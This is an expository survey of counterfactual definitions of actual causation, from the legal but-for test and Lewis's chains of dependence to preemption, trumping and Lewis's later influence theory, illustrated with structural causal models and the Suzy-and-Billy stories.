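# Counterfactual Definitions of Causation, Their Preemption Counterexamples, and the Definitions of Agency Built on Them

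## Singular causation, counterfactuals and causal models

Actual causation, which philosophers also call singular or token causation, is the relation between two particular events when one of them caused the other. Many philosophers have hoped to define it with counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened if something had gone differently. The simplest such definition counts one event as a cause of another if the second would not have happened without the first. David Hume had this idea in 1748, when he wrote that "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed", but he didn't develop it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), later empiricists avoided the idea because counterfactuals seemed obscure. In the early 1970s philosophers worked out exact truth conditions for counterfactuals in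 terms of possible worlds, and in 1973 David Lewis published the theory that made counterfactual definitions of causation popular. Philosophers have been finding counterexamples to these definitions and revising them ever since, and computer scientists have joined them since about 2000.

### Actual and type-level causation

"Smoking causes cancer" relates one kind of event to another, which philosophers call type-level causation. Whether thirty years of smoking caused Willard's cancer is a question of actual causation. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern uses both examples in his survey lecture *Actual Causality*. If asbestos caused Willard's tumour, the claim about Willard is false, but smoking may still cause cancer in general.

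Examples in this literature often involve Suzy and Billy, two children who throw stones at a window or a bottle. Christopher Hitchcock (2021), in *Pearl on Actual Causation*, uses them to illustrate the distinctive features of actual causation. If Suzy's stone breaks the window, her throw caused that particular breakage, regardless of whether stones generally break windows. The judgment depends on what actually happened. If Suzy had missed and Billy's stone had hit the window, Billy's throw would have been the cause. People usually make such judgments afterwards, since it may be hard to tell beforehand whether Suzy will throw at all. They use these judgments to decide who is to blame and who pays for the window.

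### The but-for test

Courts make judgments about singular causation every day. Anglo-American criminal and tort law usually divides the causal requirement into "cause in fact", which is the factual part, and "proximate cause", which excludes connections that are too remote or too freakish. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, by far the dominant explicit test for cause in fact is the but-for test, which asks whether the victim would have suffered the harm but for the defendant's act. When two actual events pass this test, the second counterfactually depends on the first.

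The test is attractive because it isolates whether the act made a difference to what happened. The law punishes people more heavily for bringing about a bad result than for merely trying to, which is a reason to ask whether the result would have happened anyway.

A prison sentence can depend on whether a death would have happened without the defendant's act. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Burrage v. United States* (2014), a long-time drug user named Joshua Banka had died after a binge on several drugs, including heroin he bought from Marcus Burrage. A federal statute set a minimum sentence of twenty years if death "results from" the use of the drug sold. Neither medical expert could say that Banka would have lived without the heroin; one said only that his death would have been much less likely. The trial judge told the jury that a contributing cause was enough, and the jury convicted Burrage.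 The Supreme Court reversed the conviction on that count, holding that "results from" ordinarily requires a but-for cause.

The Court appealed to common sense as much as to precedent. If the visiting team's first batter hits a home run and the team wins 1–0, everyone who knows baseball agrees that the victory resulted from the home run. If the team wins 5–2, a newspaper that credited the victory to that home run would puzzle its readers. The pitching and the league's decision to schedule the game were also necessary to the 1–0 win, but the Court considered this irrelevant because the test is not meant to pick out a single cause.

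The opinion also mentions a kind of case in which courts have not insisted on the but-for test. One attacker fatally stabs a victim at the same moment that another, acting independently, fatally shoots the victim in the head. If either attack had not happened, the victim would still have died from the other, so neither is a but-for cause, yet the stabber is generally liable for homicide. The Court did not need to accept or reject this special rule, because no expert thought the heroin alone would have killed Banka.

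### What one counterexample can do

A legal test can include a special rule for awkward cases, but a definition of the sort philosophers have wanted can't, because it must state individually necessary and jointly sufficient conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* illustrates this with the traditional definition of a Cockney as someone born within the sound of Bow Bells. On this definition, being born within earshot is necessary, since nobody born elsewhere is a Cockney, and sufficient, since everybody born there is one. An analysis of actual causation would complete the sentence "c caused e if and only if ..." in the same way.

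A definition of causation must hold in every possible case, not only in actual ones. A formula that fitted all actual cases by luck would not state what causation is. One possible counterexample is therefore enough to refute a definition, which is why the literature relies on invented stories about stones and windows. A story shows that the proposed conditions are not necessary if it contains causation but does not meet them, and that they are not sufficient if it meets them but contains no causation. The best-known long search of this kind, for a definition of knowledge, began after Edmund Gettier in 1963 published two cases of justified true belief that seemed to fall short of knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) reports that no analysis has won wide acceptance.

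As a definition, the but-for test makes counterfactual dependence both sufficient and necessary for causation, and both claims can be challenged. Sufficiency is easier to defend. Writing "Larry" depends counterfactually on writing "rr", since nobody can write the name without those letters, but writing the letters is part of writing the name, not a cause of it. Lewis therefore required the two events to be distinct, meaning that they are not identical, neither is part of the other and neither implies the other. Later theories have kept this requirement. The more serious problem is that dependence does not seem necessary, because some effects do not depend counterfactually on their causes.

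### Structural causal models

Since about 2000 most of this work has used structural causal models. A model of this kind consists of variables and, for each variable, an equation that says how its value is fixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) introduces them with a gas grill, and a three-variable piece of that example is enough here. Let G be the gas level, from 0 (off) to 3 (high). Let I be the igniter, 1 if someone presses it and 0 if not. Let F be the flame, again from 0 to 3. On the evening in question the model is:

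- G = 3
- I = 1
- F = G × I

The values of G and I come from outside the model, which makes them exogenous. F is endogenous because the model computes it, here as 3 × 1 = 3, a high flame. Unlike an equation in algebra, the third line has a direction. Gas and igniter determine the flame, and the equation can't be rearranged to conclude that the flame determines the gas. Nearly all models in this literature are acyclic, meaning that no variable influences itself through other variables, so the exogenous values determine all the rest.

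This notation can represent both type-level and singular causation. Jenn McDonald, in *Causal Models and Metaphysics*, treats the variables and the equation for F as suited to type-level structure, since they would apply to any use of the grill. Adding the assignment G = 3, I = 1 turns them into a model of one occasion.

Did pressing the igniter cause the high flame? To find out what would have happened otherwise, strike out the line I = 1 and write I = 0 in its place, leaving the other lines alone. Replacing an equation with a fixed value in this way is an intervention. The altered model reads:

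- G = 3
- I = 0
- F = G × I

Now F = 3 × 0 = 0. Without the press there would have been no flame, so the press passes the but-for test. In general, X = x is a but-for cause of Y = y in a model if X and Y actually have those values and intervening to set X to some other value changes the value of Y. The gas level passes too, since setting G to 2 brings the flame down to 2. Strictly, the cause is a variable's having a certain value. Woydt, Kersting and colleagues (2026) state explicitly in *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* that a variable by itself is never a cause.

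An intervention can also target the flame. Suppose someone pours kerosene into the grill and lights it with a match, so that the flame burns low regardless of the gas level. This replaces the equation F = G × I with F = 1 and leaves G at 3 and I at 1. Intervening on a variable can change its effects but not its causes. Lewis had ruled out the corresponding backward reasoning in ordinary language ("if the flame had been low, the gas must have been low"), which he called backtracking, because it would make effects look like causes of their own causes.

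Setting a variable to the value it already has leaves every other variable at its actual value, but, as Hitchcock notes, it can change what would have happened under further interventions. In the grill example, once an intervention fixes the flame F at its actual value of 3, setting I to 0 no longer puts the flame out, because the intervention has replaced F's equation with a constant. Definitions that apply the but-for test while holding some variables fixed rely on this effect.

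Researchers usually draw a model as a graph, with an arrow from one variable to another when the first appears in the equation for the second. Here the graph is G → F ← I. There is no arrow between G and I because neither influences the other in this model. The graph omits the form of the dependence. A badly wired grill on which pressing the igniter cuts the flame off, with F = G × (1 − I), has the same graph. The graph also omits the actual values. If nobody presses the igniter on the working grill, turning the gas up or down makes no difference that evening, but the arrow from G to F remains because gas makes a difference under some setting of the other variables. Questions of actual causation depend on the equations and the values, so the graph alone is not enough to answer them.

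The result also depends on the choice of model. The grill's flame needs oxygen, but the equation omits it and assumes there is enough. The stories about Suzy and Billy don't determine which variables to use. Hitchcock gives an example in which adding one intermediate variable to a model of the same story reverses a definition's result. McDonald accordingly divides any analysis of causation by models into a recipe for reading causes off a model, an account of which models are apt, and a choice between requiring the recipe to succeed in some apt model or in all of them. Most of the effort has gone into the recipe, but a defender who meets a counterexample can always try to argue that its model is not apt.

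### The difficult cases and the two questions

Hitchcock points out that people have known since at least 1925 that causation can occur without counterfactual dependence. Some of the strongest counterexamples to definitions that require such dependence are cases of preemption, in which one event causes an effect that a backup would otherwise have caused. Preemption has an early and a late form.

- Early preemption: something cuts off the backup process before the main process is complete, as when Billy sees Suzy throw and keeps hold of his own stone.
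- Late preemption: the backup process stops short only because the effect has already happened, as when Billy's stone arrives just after Suzy's has shattered the bottle.
- Symmetric overdetermination: two events each suffice for the effect and neither forestalls the other, as when both stones strike the window together.
- Trumping: two sufficient causes both run to completion, but a rule makes only one of them effective, as when a major and a sergeant shout the same order and the soldiers obey the senior officer.

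Courts have had to decide real cases like some of these. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that when two culpable people each did enough to produce the harm, courts hold both liable, and when one sufficient act preempted another, they hold only the preempting actor liable. The but-for test would excuse everyone in both situations. Philosophers agree less about which cases count. Lewis thought symmetric overdetermination was a poor test of any theory because people have no clear judgement about it.

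One question in the history that follows is whether the definitions have been converging, with each keeping what its predecessors got right and removing some of their failures, or whether fixing some problems has kept creating others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, decades of discussion have cast doubt on any simple counterfactual analysis. Woydt and colleagues, writing in November 2026, still describe the definition they adopt as one of several proposals, and *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026), a paper on the mathematics of counterfactuals, notes that some authors have stopped looking for a single definition and favour having several.

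The other question is whether definitions of other concepts that use counterfactuals or causal models fail in the same cases, where there is a backup, a second sufficient cause or an overriding order. Researchers now use these tools to define an agent's incentives, agency itself, intention, harm and responsibility. Some of these definitions depend directly on actual causation. Scores for responsibility and blame, as Woydt and colleagues explain, aggregate over the full set of an outcome's actual causes, so a wrong set can give a wrong score. Other definitions make no reference to actual causation and depend only on what would have happened had the agent chosen differently.

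## Lewis's analysis and the first preemption cases, 1973–1986

Until about 1970, most philosophers thought counterfactuals too obscure to use in definitions. Lewis (1973), in *Causation*, defined causation by chains of events in which each event depends counterfactually on the one before it. These chains handle early preemption but not late preemption. When Lewis reprinted the paper in 1986, he added *Postscripts to "Causation"*, in which he considered two repairs for late preemption, rejecting one and cautiously adopting the other.

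### Why counterfactuals looked obscure

The sentence "if I had struck this match, it would have lit", said of a dry match that nobody struck, must mean more than that either I didn't strike the match or it lit. On that reading, the sentence would be true of every match I leave unstruck, and so would "if I had struck this match, it would have turned into a frog". Nor can the sentence mean that striking logically entails lighting, because a struck match can stay unlit without contradiction.

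The obvious compromise is that striking the match, together with the laws of nature and some other truths such as the presence of oxygen, entails that it lights. In *Counterfactuals, Causation, and Preemption*, Collins explains why no single list of these other truths works for every counterfactual. The match would light if I struck it, but not if I struck it in the absence of oxygen, so the presence of oxygen has to be on the list for the first counterfactual and off it for the second.

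Nelson Goodman found a deeper problem in 1947. *The genesis of Lewis's counterfactual analysis of causation* (Beebee, 2022) illustrates it with the same match. If the list includes the fact that the match was dry, then striking it entails that it lit. But the match did not light, and if the list includes that fact instead of the dryness, striking the match entails that it was damp. Both lists contain only truths, and each is consistent with my striking the match. The first list seems right because the match would still have been dry if I had struck it, but it would not have stayed unlit. Goodman called facts that would still hold if the supposition were true "cotenable" with it. But this explanation of cotenability is itself a counterfactual, so we would have to establish one counterfactual before we could establish another. Goodman saw no way to avoid this.

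The list also had to include laws of nature while excluding accidental generalisations, and philosophers often told the two apart by whether they supported counterfactuals. Most empiricists who discussed causation therefore defined it by laws alone. Roughly, they took a cause to be a member of a minimal set of actual conditions that, given the laws, guaranteed the effect. This definition can count non-causes as causes. A fall in air pressure lowers a barometer reading and later brings a storm, and the reading can belong to a set of conditions that guarantees the storm even though the reading doesn't cause it. Preempted backups raise a similar problem, since they too were enough for the effect.

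### The closest possible worlds

Robert Stalnaker in 1968 and Lewis in 1973 escaped from Goodman's circle with possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have been. They assumed that we can rank worlds by their overall similarity, or closeness, to the actual one. Lewis's truth condition is as follows:

"If A were the case, C would be the case" is true if and only if either A holds in no possible world, or some world where A and C both hold is closer to the actual world than any world where A holds and C does not.

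The ranking of worlds by closeness determines what stays the same under each supposition, so no one has to list the cotenable facts in advance. If the match is in fact dry, a world where I strike it and it lights is closer to the actual world than one where I strike it and it is damp, because the dampness is a further departure from the facts.

Some of the logic of counterfactuals follows from the ranking of worlds by closeness alone. Adding a condition to a supposition, such as "and there is no oxygen", can change what would have happened. Collins compares closest worlds with closest towns. If the closest town has no bank, the closest town with a restaurant may still have one. Counterfactuals are also not transitive. "If A, then C" does not follow from "if A, then B" and "if B, then C", because the closest worlds where B holds may not be worlds where A holds.

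Collins, Hall and Paul, in *Counterfactuals and Causation*, discuss a well-known objection about how to judge closeness between worlds. If President Nixon had pressed the nuclear button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust. Yet a world where he presses it and some small fault prevents the war looks far more like ours than a world in ruins. Lewis answered that we should work out which kind of similarity makes the counterfactuals we already accept come out true, rather than start from a first impression. He concluded that a close world matches actual history until shortly before the supposed change. A small local violation of the laws, a "small miracle", then brings the change about, and afterwards events follow the actual laws. On his view, later resemblance to our world counts for little or nothing.

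This ranking supports Lewis's ban on backtracking, which is reasoning from a changed effect to a changed cause. If we used backtracking counterfactuals to test for causation, the storm would depend on the barometer, because without the low reading the pressure would not have fallen and there would have been no storm. Under the ban, the pressure still falls, the barometer malfunctions, and the storm still comes.

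Lewis wanted the direction from past to future to follow from facts about our world, so that backward causation would remain possible. He argued that one small miracle can make history leave its actual course, but that rejoining that course afterwards would take many, because events leave so many traces. Adam Elga objected in 2000 with the example of someone who cracks an egg into a hot pan. If we start from the cooked egg, shift a few molecules, and run the laws backwards, the egg stays in the pan and slowly rots as we go back in time, and never leaps up into its shell. In the resulting history nobody cracked the egg, yet one small miracle is enough to make it match ours exactly from then on.

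Collins and colleagues think a defender of counterfactual definitions can accept this. The defender can adopt a rule: take the state of the world at the time of the supposed cause, change just enough to remove the cause, and let the world evolve forward under the actual laws. Backward causation then needs separate treatment, but the rule is enough for the cases below. It works much like an intervention in a structural causal model.

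### Dependence and chains

Lewis had wanted a counterfactual definition of causation since long before he had a theory of counterfactuals. Beebee found the first version in a term paper from 1958, when he was about seventeen. His teacher, Jerome Shaffer, gave the paper an A but raised a counterexample in which a book is held up by both a table and a rope tied to the ceiling. The book would stay where it is if either support were removed, so neither passes the but-for test, though "surely either one is" a cause. Lewis tried several answers. In 1961 he suggested that when one drug cures a patient and neutralises another that would also have cured the patient, we may either affirm or deny that the first drug caused the cure. As late as May 1971 he was still equating causation with dependence and admitting that overdetermination was a problem for this view. Beebee dates his solution to late 1972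 or early 1973.

The solution separates causation from causal dependence. For two distinct events c and e that both occur:

- e causally depends on c if and only if e would not have occurred without c.
- A causal chain is a finite sequence of actual events, each of which causally depends on the one before.
- c is a cause of e if and only if a causal chain leads from c to e.

The general definition of causal dependence also requires that e would occur if c did. When both events occur, this condition holds automatically, because no world is closer to the actual world than the actual world.

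A single dependence is a chain with one link, so whatever passes the but-for test still counts as a cause. Some events that fail the test also count. Counterfactual dependence is not transitive, so c can begin a chain that ends in e even though e would have happened without c.

### The two assassins

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the definition with two assassins, A and B, who have agreed that one of them will shoot a dictator. Both take aim. A pulls the trigger, B sees this and doesn't fire, and A's bullet kills the dictator. This is early preemption, because B's attempt ends before A's bullet arrives.

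If A had not taken aim, B would have fired and the dictator would have died anyway. So if causation were simply dependence, A's taking aim would not be a cause of the death. B's taking aim would not be one either, since A would have fired without it. The but-for test therefore doesn't distinguish A, who killed the dictator, from B.

A's bullet, halfway to its target, depends on A's taking aim, because otherwise that bullet would not have been in the air. The death in turn depends on the bullet. If the bullet had vanished at that moment, with everything earlier unchanged, the dictator would have survived, because B had already seen A pull the trigger and held fire, and nothing else was on its way. A chain of two dependences connects A's taking aim to the death, so A's taking aim is a cause.

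At the end of the 1973 paper, Lewis answered the objection that if the bullet had not been in flight, A would not have fired, and then B would have. The objection relies on backtracking. Without backtracking, if the bullet had not been in flight, A would still have fired and stopped B from firing, but A's shot would somehow have failed to put the bullet in flight. Hall points out in *Two Concepts of Causation* that backtracking would both add false causes, as with the barometer, and destroy dependences that a definition needs.

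No chain of dependence leads from B's taking aim to the death. B's taking aim had effects, such as B's lowering the gun a moment later, but the death depends on none of them. If B had not lowered the gun, A's bullet would still have killed the dictator. A bullet from B's gun could have linked B's aim to the death, but B never fired.

Chains of dependence also handle acts that make their effects less likely. In the postscripts, Lewis imagines a reliable machine that is already running and will very probably produce some result. Someone turns it off and starts an unreliable machine, which happens to work. This person lowered the probability of the result but still caused it, because once the reliable machine was off, the result depended on the unreliable one working, and that depended on the person starting it.

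Lewis's definition makes causation transitive. In an example of Hall's, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and walks on unharmed. The hiker would not have ducked without the boulder, and would not have walked on without ducking. These dependences form a chain, so the definition counts the boulder as a cause of the hiker's walking on. Many philosophers find this absurd. Lewis accepted it, and suggested that we resist it because boulders generally stop hikers, a fact that is irrelevant to what this boulder did.

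A few philosophers doubt that preemption called for any of this. David Coady's dissertation, *Preemption and the Counterfactual Analysis of Causation* (1999), calls the view that the simple but-for definition fails a "widely accepted dogma" and the debate over how to respond premature.

### Symmetric overdetermination

The postscripts call two events *redundant causes* of a third if all three occur, the third would still have occurred if only one of the two had, and it would not have occurred if neither had. The assassins fit this definition. So does a firing squad whose members all shoot a prisoner at the same moment, if we extend the definition to more than two causes. The firing squad is a case of symmetric overdetermination, because each bullet is enough to kill the prisoner and none preempts another.

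Under Lewis's definition, no individual shot is a cause of the prisoner's death, because the prisoner would still have died if any one of the shots had not been fired. Considering intermediate events doesn't change this result, because if one bullet had vanished in mid-air, the others would still have reached the heart.

Lewis did not regard this as a refutation. He called such cases "useless as test cases because I lack firm naïve opinions about them". In the postscripts he turned this into a general method. A definition must agree with our firm common-sense opinions about any case that is not too far-fetched. If we have no firm opinion about a case, we may accept the answer given by whichever definition does best on the clear cases. Lewis called these undecided cases "spoils to the victor", a phrase he borrowed from David Armstrong. He thought it would be even better if the definition gave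 no definite answer about them, since that would explain our hesitation.

The method is reasonable, but it depends on whose opinions count as common sense. Shaffer had no doubt in 1958 that the table and the rope were both causes. Courts hold both parties liable, which also suggests that both are causes, although a court can find someone liable without deciding that they caused the harm.

Another response is to deny that symmetric overdetermination ever happens. Martin Bunzl argued in 1979 that supposed examples are either preemption, where one process produced the effect before the other could, or joint causation, where the two together produced an effect that neither would have produced alone. An example from Lewis's postscripts shows how the second possibility might work. Two neurons stimulate a third at the same moment, and Lewis supposes, as a fiction, that a neuron fires more vigorously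 under double stimulation. If the vigorous firing is a different event from the feeble one that a single stimulus would have produced, it depends on both neurons and neither is redundant. If it is the same event occurring in a different manner, the redundancy remains. Lewis thought that a full description of the facts would not settle which it is. Defending the but-for test with Bunzl's argument therefore requires a view about how much two firings, or two deaths, can differ and still be the same event.

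### Suzy and Billy

Late preemption is harder to dismiss, because people have firm opinions about it. Lewis had raised the problem by 1986, but almost everyone now uses a story that Hall published in 2004 and that other writers have since translated into equations. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. Both have perfect aim, but Suzy throws a split second earlier. Her rock shatters the bottle, and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle had been. Suzy's throw, not Billy's, caused the shattering.

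Without Suzy's throw, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle, so the but-for test fails as it did with the assassins. But this time the chain of dependence fails too. The table shows the result of removing each event on the path of Suzy's rock to the bottle, one at a time, while leaving everything earlier in place.

| Event taken away | Does it depend on Suzy's throw? | What would have happened to the bottle? | Does the shattering depend on it? |
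|---|---|---|---|
| Suzy's throw | – | Billy's rock shatters it | No |
| Suzy's rock halfway to the bottle | Yes | Billy's rock shatters it | No |
| Suzy's rock just short of the bottle | Yes | Billy's rock shatters it | No |
| Suzy's rock striking the glass | Yes | Billy's rock shatters it a moment later | No |

Every event in the rock's flight depends on the throw, but the shattering depends on none of those events, so the chain of dependence never reaches it. Adding more intermediate events would not help, because Billy's rock is following throughout the flight and would cause a shattering if the first rock did not.

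In the assassins case, B had already given up before the death, so the bullet could serve as a link in the causal chain from that moment on. No such link is available here, because Billy's rock could still shatter the bottle right up until the bottle shatters. Lewis's 1973 definition therefore implies that neither throw caused the shattering, although the bottle would not have shattered if nobody had thrown. Lewis also can't treat this as an unclear case that his theory may settle either way, because it is an ordinary event and the right answer is obvious.

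### Fragile events

Billy's rock would have broken the bottle slightly later and probably in a slightly different way, so perhaps it would have caused a different shattering from the one that occurred. If so, the actual shattering depends on Suzy's throw, and even the simple but-for test gives the right answer.

In the postscripts, Lewis calls an event more *fragile* the less its timing and details could have varied without making it a different event. Ordinary speech is flexible about how fragile events are. When a singer has laryngitis, we can say that the organisers should have postponed the performance, which treats it as something that could have happened later. We can also say that they should have cancelled it and scheduled another, and mean the same thing. Lewis concluded that there is often no right answer to how fragile an event is.

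Lewis rejected a policy of treating all effects as very fragile, although that vagueness might seem to leave room for the repair. The policy conflicts with the ordinary assumption that an event can be delayed, and it makes too many things count as causes. Suppose that a poison kills more slowly and painfully on a full stomach, and that someone eats dinner, drinks the poison and dies. Without the dinner, the death would have been quicker and less painful. If deaths are fragile, that would have been a different death, so the dinner counts as a cause of the actual one, which seems wrong.

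In another 1986 essay, Lewis made a similar point: if events were fragile, a doctor who kept a patient alive until 4:12, when the patient would otherwise have died at 4:08, would be a cause of the patient's death. Hall replies that this example proves less than it seems to. If the doctor had kept the patient alive for another year, the eventual death would clearly have been a different one, and it would depend on the doctor's work even if events in general were not fragile. Hall suggests that we hesitate to call the doctor a cause because we usually mention only salient causes, whereas a definition like Lewis's is meant to include all of them. A defender of fragile events could say the same about the dinner.

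A case that Hall credits to Stephen Yablo is more damaging. Billy throws a Smart Rock, which has sensors, a computer, a very fast propulsion system and instructions to make sure that the bottle shatters exactly when and how it actually does. Suzy's throw is perfect, so the Smart Rock does nothing. If her rock had been missing or off course at any point, the Smart Rock would have swooped in and produced an identical shattering. However fragile the shattering is, it does not depend on Suzy's throw, yet she broke the bottle. The repair therefore fails to count her throw as a cause when it plainly is one, and nobody can explain that away as a matter of salience.

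Peter van Inwagen had proposed the stronger view that an event could not have had different causes from its actual ones. On this view, the Smart Rock's shattering would be a different event after all. Lewis rejected this view because it would make it trivially true that the effect would not have occurred without its cause, and the definition would explain nothing. The view is also implausible, since an investigator can consider several hypotheses about what caused the same event.

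### Quasi-dependence

Lewis's other repair starts from the idea that Billy has nothing to do with what happens between Suzy's hand and the bottle. If Suzy threw in exactly the same way under the same laws of nature, but Billy were absent, the shattering would depend on her throw. The process from throw to shattering would be the same, and only its surroundings would differ. Lewis thought that whether a process is causal depends on its own character and on the laws, so if it is causal when Suzy throws alone, it is causal when Billy throws too. He said that in the original story the shattering *quasi-depends* on Suzy's throw, and he proposed allowing either dependence or quasi-dependence at each step of a causal chain.

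Billy's throw does not count as a cause under quasi-dependence. If Billy had thrown alone, his rock would have struck the bottle and shattered it. In the actual story his rock strikes nothing, so the process that would have made his throw a cause is missing. Quasi-dependence also handles the Smart Rock, because the Smart Rock can be removed from the comparison situation too. Removing the backup usually leaves plain dependence between cause and effect, so quasi-dependence can also handle the assassins without relying on transitivity.

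Hall thinks the underlying idea is right but that Lewis stated it too loosely. Suppose someone lights a fuse and a bomb explodes. Whether the lighting caused the explosion depends on whether that fuse led to that bomb, so these two events alone don't make up a "process" of the required kind. Hall instead starts with the set containing an effect and all its causes back to some earlier time. He holds that any set of events with the same intrinsic character as this one, under the same laws, has the same causal relations. This principle mentions causes, but a definition of causation can use it without circularity, because in the situation without Billy the causes are just the events on which the shattering depends. The result can then be carried over to the original story. The match between the two situations must be approximate, because the gravity of Billy's rock slightly alters the path of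 Suzy's. Hall does not say how close the match must be.

There is also a conflict with the idea that dependence is always sufficient for causation. Hall imagines Suzy and Billy as adults in a war. Suzy is flying a bomber, and Billy, her escort, shoots down an enemy fighter hundreds of miles away that would otherwise have shot her down. She bombs the target and never learns of the fight. The bombing depends on Billy's shot, so on Lewis's definition his shot is a cause of it. But if the enemy pilot's commanders had been about to call him home, the bombing would not have depended on Billy's shot, even though the shot, Suzy's flight and the bombing could all have been exactly the same. Whether Billy's shot made a difference therefore depends on the commanders' plans, which are not part of any process connecting his shot to the bombing. Hall concludes that there are two concepts of causation: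 *dependence*, which is just counterfactual dependence, and *production*, which is intrinsic to a process. Billy's shot is not a cause of the bombing in the second sense.

Lewis did not split the concept of causation. He remained dissatisfied with quasi-dependence, and cases of trumping helped persuade him to replace it. In these cases, the process that starts from an ineffective cause runs to completion exactly as it would have if that cause had been the effective one.

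## Trumping and Lewis's second theory, 1999–2004

In *Causation as Influence*, Lewis (2004) gave up quasi-dependence and proposed a new counterfactual theory. The text comes from lectures he gave at Harvard in March 1999. He described it as mostly lessons he had learned from his students, including Jonathan Schaffer, who had discovered trumping.

### Two wizards and two officers

Schaffer, in *Trumping Preemption* (2000), imagines a law of magic under which the first spell of the day takes effect at midnight. At noon Merlin casts a spell to turn the prince into a frog. At six in the evening Morgana casts the same spell, and nobody casts any other spells that day. At midnight the prince becomes a frog. Schaffer thinks it is clear that Merlin's spell caused this and Morgana's did not, because under this law only the first spell counts.

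Lewis credits Bas van Fraassen with a trumping example that doesn't involve magic. A major and a sergeant both shout "Advance!" at the same moment. The soldiers hear both, but they advance because the major told them to.

In the earlier preemption cases, the backup's causal chain was always "cut" before it could produce the effect. Assassin B never fired, and Billy's rock never touched the bottle. Lewis had believed that all preemption worked this way, and some later theories relied on the same assumption. But Morgana's spell has no missing steps, because the spells act at a distance, with no events between the casting and the transformation.

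Chains of dependence don't identify Merlin's spell as a cause. The transformation doesn't depend directly on his spell, since Morgana's would have been enough, and there are no intermediate events from which to build a chain. Treating the transformation as fragile doesn't help either, because Morgana's spell would have produced the same frog at the same moment. Quasi-dependence counts Merlin's spell as a cause, but it also counts Morgana's. If she had cast her spell alone under the same laws, the transformation would have depended on it, and whatever connects her spell to the frog is the same in both situations.

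One could object that the soldiers are really a case of cutting, because hearing the major may block the sergeant's signal somewhere in each soldier's brain. Lewis replied that we don't know whether this happens, so it is at least possible that it doesn't. Collins answered similarly to people who find the wizards too far-fetched, arguing that for all we know, some actual causes work like Merlin's spell, so an adequate theory has to allow for them.

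### Double prevention

Trumping was one of five reasons Lewis gave for calling quasi-dependence a bad idea. Another involves a world where flying objects sometimes make small random jumps. In the original case, Suzy's rock shatters the bottle before Billy's identical rock reaches the place where the bottle was. Billy's throw, the flight of his rock until just before it gets there, the impact of Suzy's rock and the shattering together closely match what would happen if Billy threw alone and his rock jumped forward just before impact. If that happened, the shattering would depend on Billy's throw, so in the original case the shattering quasi-depends on his throw, which is the wrong answer. Lewis also thought it possible for God to be a third party to every causal relation, in which case causation would not be intrinsic to natural processes.

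His other two reasons come from double prevention, in which one event prevents something that would have prevented the effect. Lewis illustrates it with four billiard balls. Ball 1 is heading for ball 3 and would stop it from hitting ball 4. Ball 2 collides with ball 1 first, so ball 3 hits ball 4. The collision of 3 and 4 therefore depends on the collision of 1 and 2. This dependence is not intrinsic to what happens between the two collisions, since another obstacle in ball 1's path would have removed it. The same is true in Hall's example of the escort pilot who shot down a distant enemy fighter.

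No ball or signal travels from one collision to the other, so there may be no chain of events between them. Quasi-dependence requires such a chain, to compare with a chain in some simpler situation. Lewis thought cases of double prevention were very common.

### Influence

The new theory began as a correction to the idea of fragile events. L. A. Paul had proposed that an event e causally depends on c if, without c, e would not have occurred or would have occurred later. On this definition, the shattering depends on Suzy's throw because the throw hastened it, even if a slightly later shattering would have been the same event. Lewis saw no reason to favor lateness over earliness, or an event's timing over its manner.

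Lewis therefore introduced the term *alteration* for an event specified down to its exact time and manner. The alterations of a shattering include the one that actually occurs and others that differ slightly from it. He left open whether these others are versions of the same event or different events, so that his theory would not depend on the answer.

He applied alterations to causes as well. The closest world in which c does not occur may be one where an almost identical event occurs instead, with almost identical effects, and so comparing the actual world with that one would show little. The new theory looks at many variations of the cause:

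- c *influences* e if and only if there is a substantial range of alterations of c (c₁, c₂ and so on, none too distant from the actual one) and a corresponding range of alterations of e (e₁, e₂ and so on, not all alike), such that e₁ would have occurred if c₁ had, e₂ would have occurred if c₂ had, and so on.
- c *causes* e if and only if a chain of influence leads from c to e.

Lewis compares this to finding out how a complicated machine is connected by wiggling one part at a time and watching what else wiggles. We can't wiggle past events, but we can ask how the effect would have varied if the cause had varied. The table shows this for the two officers.

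| Major's order | Sergeant's order | What the soldiers do |
|---|---|---|
| Advance | Advance | Advance (the actual case) |
| None | Advance | Advance |
| Advance | None | Advance |
| Take cover | Advance | Take cover |
| Retreat | Advance | Retreat |
| Advance | Take cover | Advance |
| Advance | Retreat | Advance |

The but-for test uses only the rows in which one officer is silent, and these rows do not distinguish the officers. But changing the major's order changes what the soldiers do, whereas they still advance if the sergeant's order changes. So the major's order influences the advance and the sergeant's does not. The same is true of the wizards. If Merlin had cast a king-to-kangaroo spell, the king would have become a kangaroo at midnight, but a different spell from Morgana would have made no difference.

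Suzy's throw also influences the shattering. If her rock had been heavier, or if she had thrown it a little sooner or aimed at the bottle's neck, the bottle would have shattered differently. The same changes to Billy's throw, with Suzy's held fixed, would leave the shattering almost unchanged.

### How much influence is enough

"Almost" is necessary because Billy's rock exerts a tiny gravitational pull on Suzy's, and so does every planet. Lewis thought we could usually ignore such differences, just as we call a box empty when it contains a little dust. If the two throws were nearly identical, removing Suzy's might also make only a minute difference, but altering her throw would still affect the shattering much more than altering Billy's would. On this theory causation comes in degrees, and when we say that only Suzy broke the bottle, we treat a big difference of degree as all-or-nothing.

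The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a more serious difficulty. If Billy had thrown early enough to beat Suzy, the bottle would have shattered earlier and in a different way. If the sergeant had shouted a different order before the major spoke, the soldiers would have obeyed it. Billy's throw and the sergeant's order therefore both have more than negligible influence. Lewis answered that when we compare the two throws, we should set aside as "too distant" any alteration in which Billy's rock arrives first. He accepted that this was vague, and hoped it was vague in the same way as our ordinary concept of causation.

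Circularity seems a bigger problem here than vagueness. The throws are only a split second apart, so making Billy's throw a split second earlier counts as too distant an alteration, but a change of the same size to Suzy's throw counts as relevant. Length of time therefore can't be the measure of distance. Lewis excluded the earlier versions of Billy's throw because they would make it the preempting cause, but a definition of causation can't use that criterion without assuming what it is supposed to explain.

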